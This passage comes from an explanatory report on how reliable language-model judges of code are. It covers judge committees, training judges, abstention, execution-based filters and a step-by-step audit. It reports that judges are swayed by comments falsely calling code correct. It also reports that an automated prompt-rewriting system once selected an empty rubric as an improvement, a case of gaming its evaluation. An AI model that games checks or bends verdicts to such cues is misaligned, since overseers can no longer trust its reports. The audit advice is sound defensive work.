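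A model's skill at writing queries was a poor guide to its skill at judging them. CodeGemma 7B was among the five best writers, but it judged almost every model's queries no better than chance. How well a judge did also depended on which model had written the queries. When gpt-oss-120b was the only judge, its acceptance rate was more than 80 percentage points higher for correct queries than for wrong ones if Code Llama 34B had written them, but less than 40 points higher over all six writers. Code Llama could not tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones.

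The false acceptance rates are probably based on few wrong solutions, since five of the six writers solved almost every request. Ullah and Serwadda did not test edited or repeated queries, so the experiment covers only one of the three failures. A committee is unlikely to remove a bias that its members share. All six judges in the contest-program experiment became more lenient when a comment called the code correct, so a committee that required all of them to agree would too.

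Training a model to judge code did more to reduce presentation bias. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. They had other models attempt programming-contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, ran tests on every attempt, and built 50,000 training lists in which each wrong program had failed at least half of its tests. The model being trained wrote 16 answers for each list and received a reward for every answer that named the correct program.

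The researchers then evaluated the models on new problems. In one evaluation, they added misleading cues, such as comments that called wrong programs correct or the correct program wrong. In another, the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model (14 billion parameters) by the maximum length of its reasoning during training. Guessing would score about 32%.

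| Maximum reasoning length (tokens) | Ordinary wrong programs (%) | With misleading cues (%) | Nearly correct wrong programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 73.2 | 58.1 | 54.6 |
| 8,192 | 78.4 | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| 16,384 | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 |

Misleading cues lowered accuracy by 4 points with the longest reasoning and by 15 with the shortest. The training lists did not contain these cues, so the model had not learned to ignore them in training. Even the best model chose the wrong program a third of the time when the alternatives were nearly correct. Longer reasoning also made training more expensive. At the paper's prices, training the 14B model would cost about $29,000 with the longest reasoning limit and $7,000 with the shortest.

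Venkatkrishna and colleagues also replaced the programs with ones by stronger models, again limiting the wrong programs to those that failed at least half of their tests. Accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 83.7%, whereas nearly correct programs lowered it by 21 points. Stronger models' code may therefore be harder to judge mainly because its mistakes are subtler, rather than because of how it looks. The stronger models were open ones such as Llama 3.1 70B, which are much less capable than current ones.

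These trained models also can't decide whether to merge a single patch. Every list contained exactly one correct program, so the models learned to pick the best candidate and would presumably pick one even if every candidate were wrong.

A judge could avoid this problem by declining to answer, provided it could detect when it had no basis for a verdict. Aly and colleagues tested a signal for this with MARCH, a system designed to check claims against retrieved documents. They applied it to pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench. For each program, one agent forms an opinion, a second turns the opinion into separate claims, and a third checks those claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The system picks the program for which more claims pass the check.

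MARCH rated the two programs equally good in 78% to 95% of comparisons. It often used the same questions for both, and the answers didn't distinguish them. In a comparison between `transfer` and a corrected version, for example, the answer to "Does the function check the balance first?" is yes for both, while "What happens to the source account if the target is missing?" would separate them. The third agent also agreed with 80.7% of the claims it checked.

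The researchers therefore withheld a verdict whenever the questions about both programs were identical. MARCH then answered 50.6% of the comparisons, and its accuracy rose from 20.7% over all comparisons to 36.9% on those it answered. A tie counts as a mistake because one program in each pair is correct. These figures imply that only about 4% of the withheld verdicts would have been right, so identical questions were a good sign that a verdict would be wrong. But the same model was right on 73.4% of all comparisons when the researchers asked it directly which program was correct.

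A simpler rule, which works with any judge, is to withhold a verdict when repeated runs disagree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen3-4B gave different verdicts on 16.4% of the solution-writing pairs when asked twice. If the published rates describe the same pairs, sending the inconsistent ones to a person would raise the judge's accuracy from 71.5% on all pairs to about 76% on those that remain. Like majority voting, this doesn't remove errors that the judge repeats.

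### Running the code

Many judges reject correct code, and running the code can reveal some of these mistakes. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, Jin and Chen's filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to an acceptance. It also does so if only the original passes. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and prompts the judge again, up to twice.

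The table shows averages over five judges, all using the prompt that had caused the most false rejections. The false acceptance averages are calculated from the paper's results for each judge.

| Problem set | Correct programs rejected, before (%) | After (%) | Buggy programs accepted, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| MBPP | 69.0 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
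| QuixBugs | 51.0 | 24.0 | 14.5 | 16.5 |

The filter greatly reduced false rejections, but it had access to the benchmark's own tests. A team with tests that good could run them directly and would have little need for a judge to assess whether the code works. The experiment doesn't show how the filter would perform with only model-written tests, which a team without other tests would have to rely on.

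The filter also never reviews acceptances, and it can overturn a correct rejection. Suppose a judge rejects `transfer` and proposes a version that first checks for a missing account. Both versions pass the function's two existing tests. Unless GPT-4o's extra tests cover a missing account, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and accepts the faulty function. Jin and Chen likewise attribute the extra false acceptances on QuixBugs to its shallow tests.

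The before and after figures appear to come from different runs. The filter can change a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse, so it can't reduce false acceptances. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate fell from 7.8% to 6.4% on HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate before filtering is also higher here than in the main experiment (46.0% compared with 36.0%), although the prompt was the same. These differences are too small to explain most of the improvement, but they make its exact size uncertain.

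Model-written tests also contain errors. A 2026 audit checked such tests against the known correct patch. Of the tests that could be checked decisively, 61.9% failed on that patch. A team that relied on them would reject good code, as gpt-oss-20b's own tests did in the upgrade experiment. The audit also found a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 between an LLM judge's verdicts and execution results. Because the tests are so unreliable, a disagreement between judge and test doesn't establish which one is wrong.

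Still, a test is easier to check than a verdict, because a programmer can compare the test's input and expected output with the task description. If the test is correct, the team can run it on every later version of the code.

Wahi used fixed checks to control a system that rewrites an agent's instructions. A model reviews each proposed change, but a failed check blocks the change even if the model approves. The system also undoes a change if the agent's pass rate falls afterwards. In about 50 rounds, the checks stopped or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate fell. Wahi did not compare these results with a run without the checks, so their overall benefit is unknown. One of the 13 changes was the empty rubric that the system had once selected as an improvement, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human check caught it.

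### Auditing a judge before use

None of these remedies is reliable enough for a team to adopt without measuring its effect on their own code. The audit below covers all three failures.

1. Collect about 60 correct solutions from the team's own work and make a faulty copy of each. Remove a transaction, for example, or change an output format that another program reads. Confirm every label with a test that passes on the original and fails on the copy. Add some real mistakes from the team's bug history, because planted faults can be easier to spot.
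2. Grade everything twice with the same prompt and model version, and count the verdicts that change.
3. Grade everything again after edits that don't affect behaviour. Add a comment that calls the code correct, remove all comments, and rename the variables, one edit at a time.

The first step measures false acceptance and false rejection separately. Sixty faulty solutions are enough for a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. If the judge accepts none of them, its rate on similar faults is below 5% with 95% confidence. If it accepts three, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%.

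The second step shows how many changes to expect by chance in the third. Random flips should go in both directions about equally often. If 12 verdicts change after someone adds the comment, seven new acceptances and five new rejections would be consistent with random flips. Eleven new acceptances and one new rejection would be strong evidence of bias, since chance produces a split at least that uneven only 0.6% of the time. The team should count these changes separately for correct and faulty solutions to see whether the edit makes the judge worse at telling them apart.

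A team tuning the prompt on one set of solutions needs a second set for the final measurement. Wahi divided a suite of 100 contract-review cases into 81 for tuning and 19 held back. One round of changes raised the agent's pass rate by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the held-back cases, which is reasonable evidence that the improvement was general. Smaller suites left only four to eight cases for the final check, so a single case changed the result by 12 to 25 points.

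Wahi also recommends including a case that a system can pass only by cheating, such as one whose reference answer is deliberately wrong. A perfect score then indicates that the answers have leaked. The same check works in a judge audit if an automated system tunes the prompt.

The team needs to repeat the audit whenever it changes the judge, its prompt or the model that writes the code. It can reuse the original solutions if it hasn't tuned the prompt on them, but it should add faulty code from any new code-writing model.
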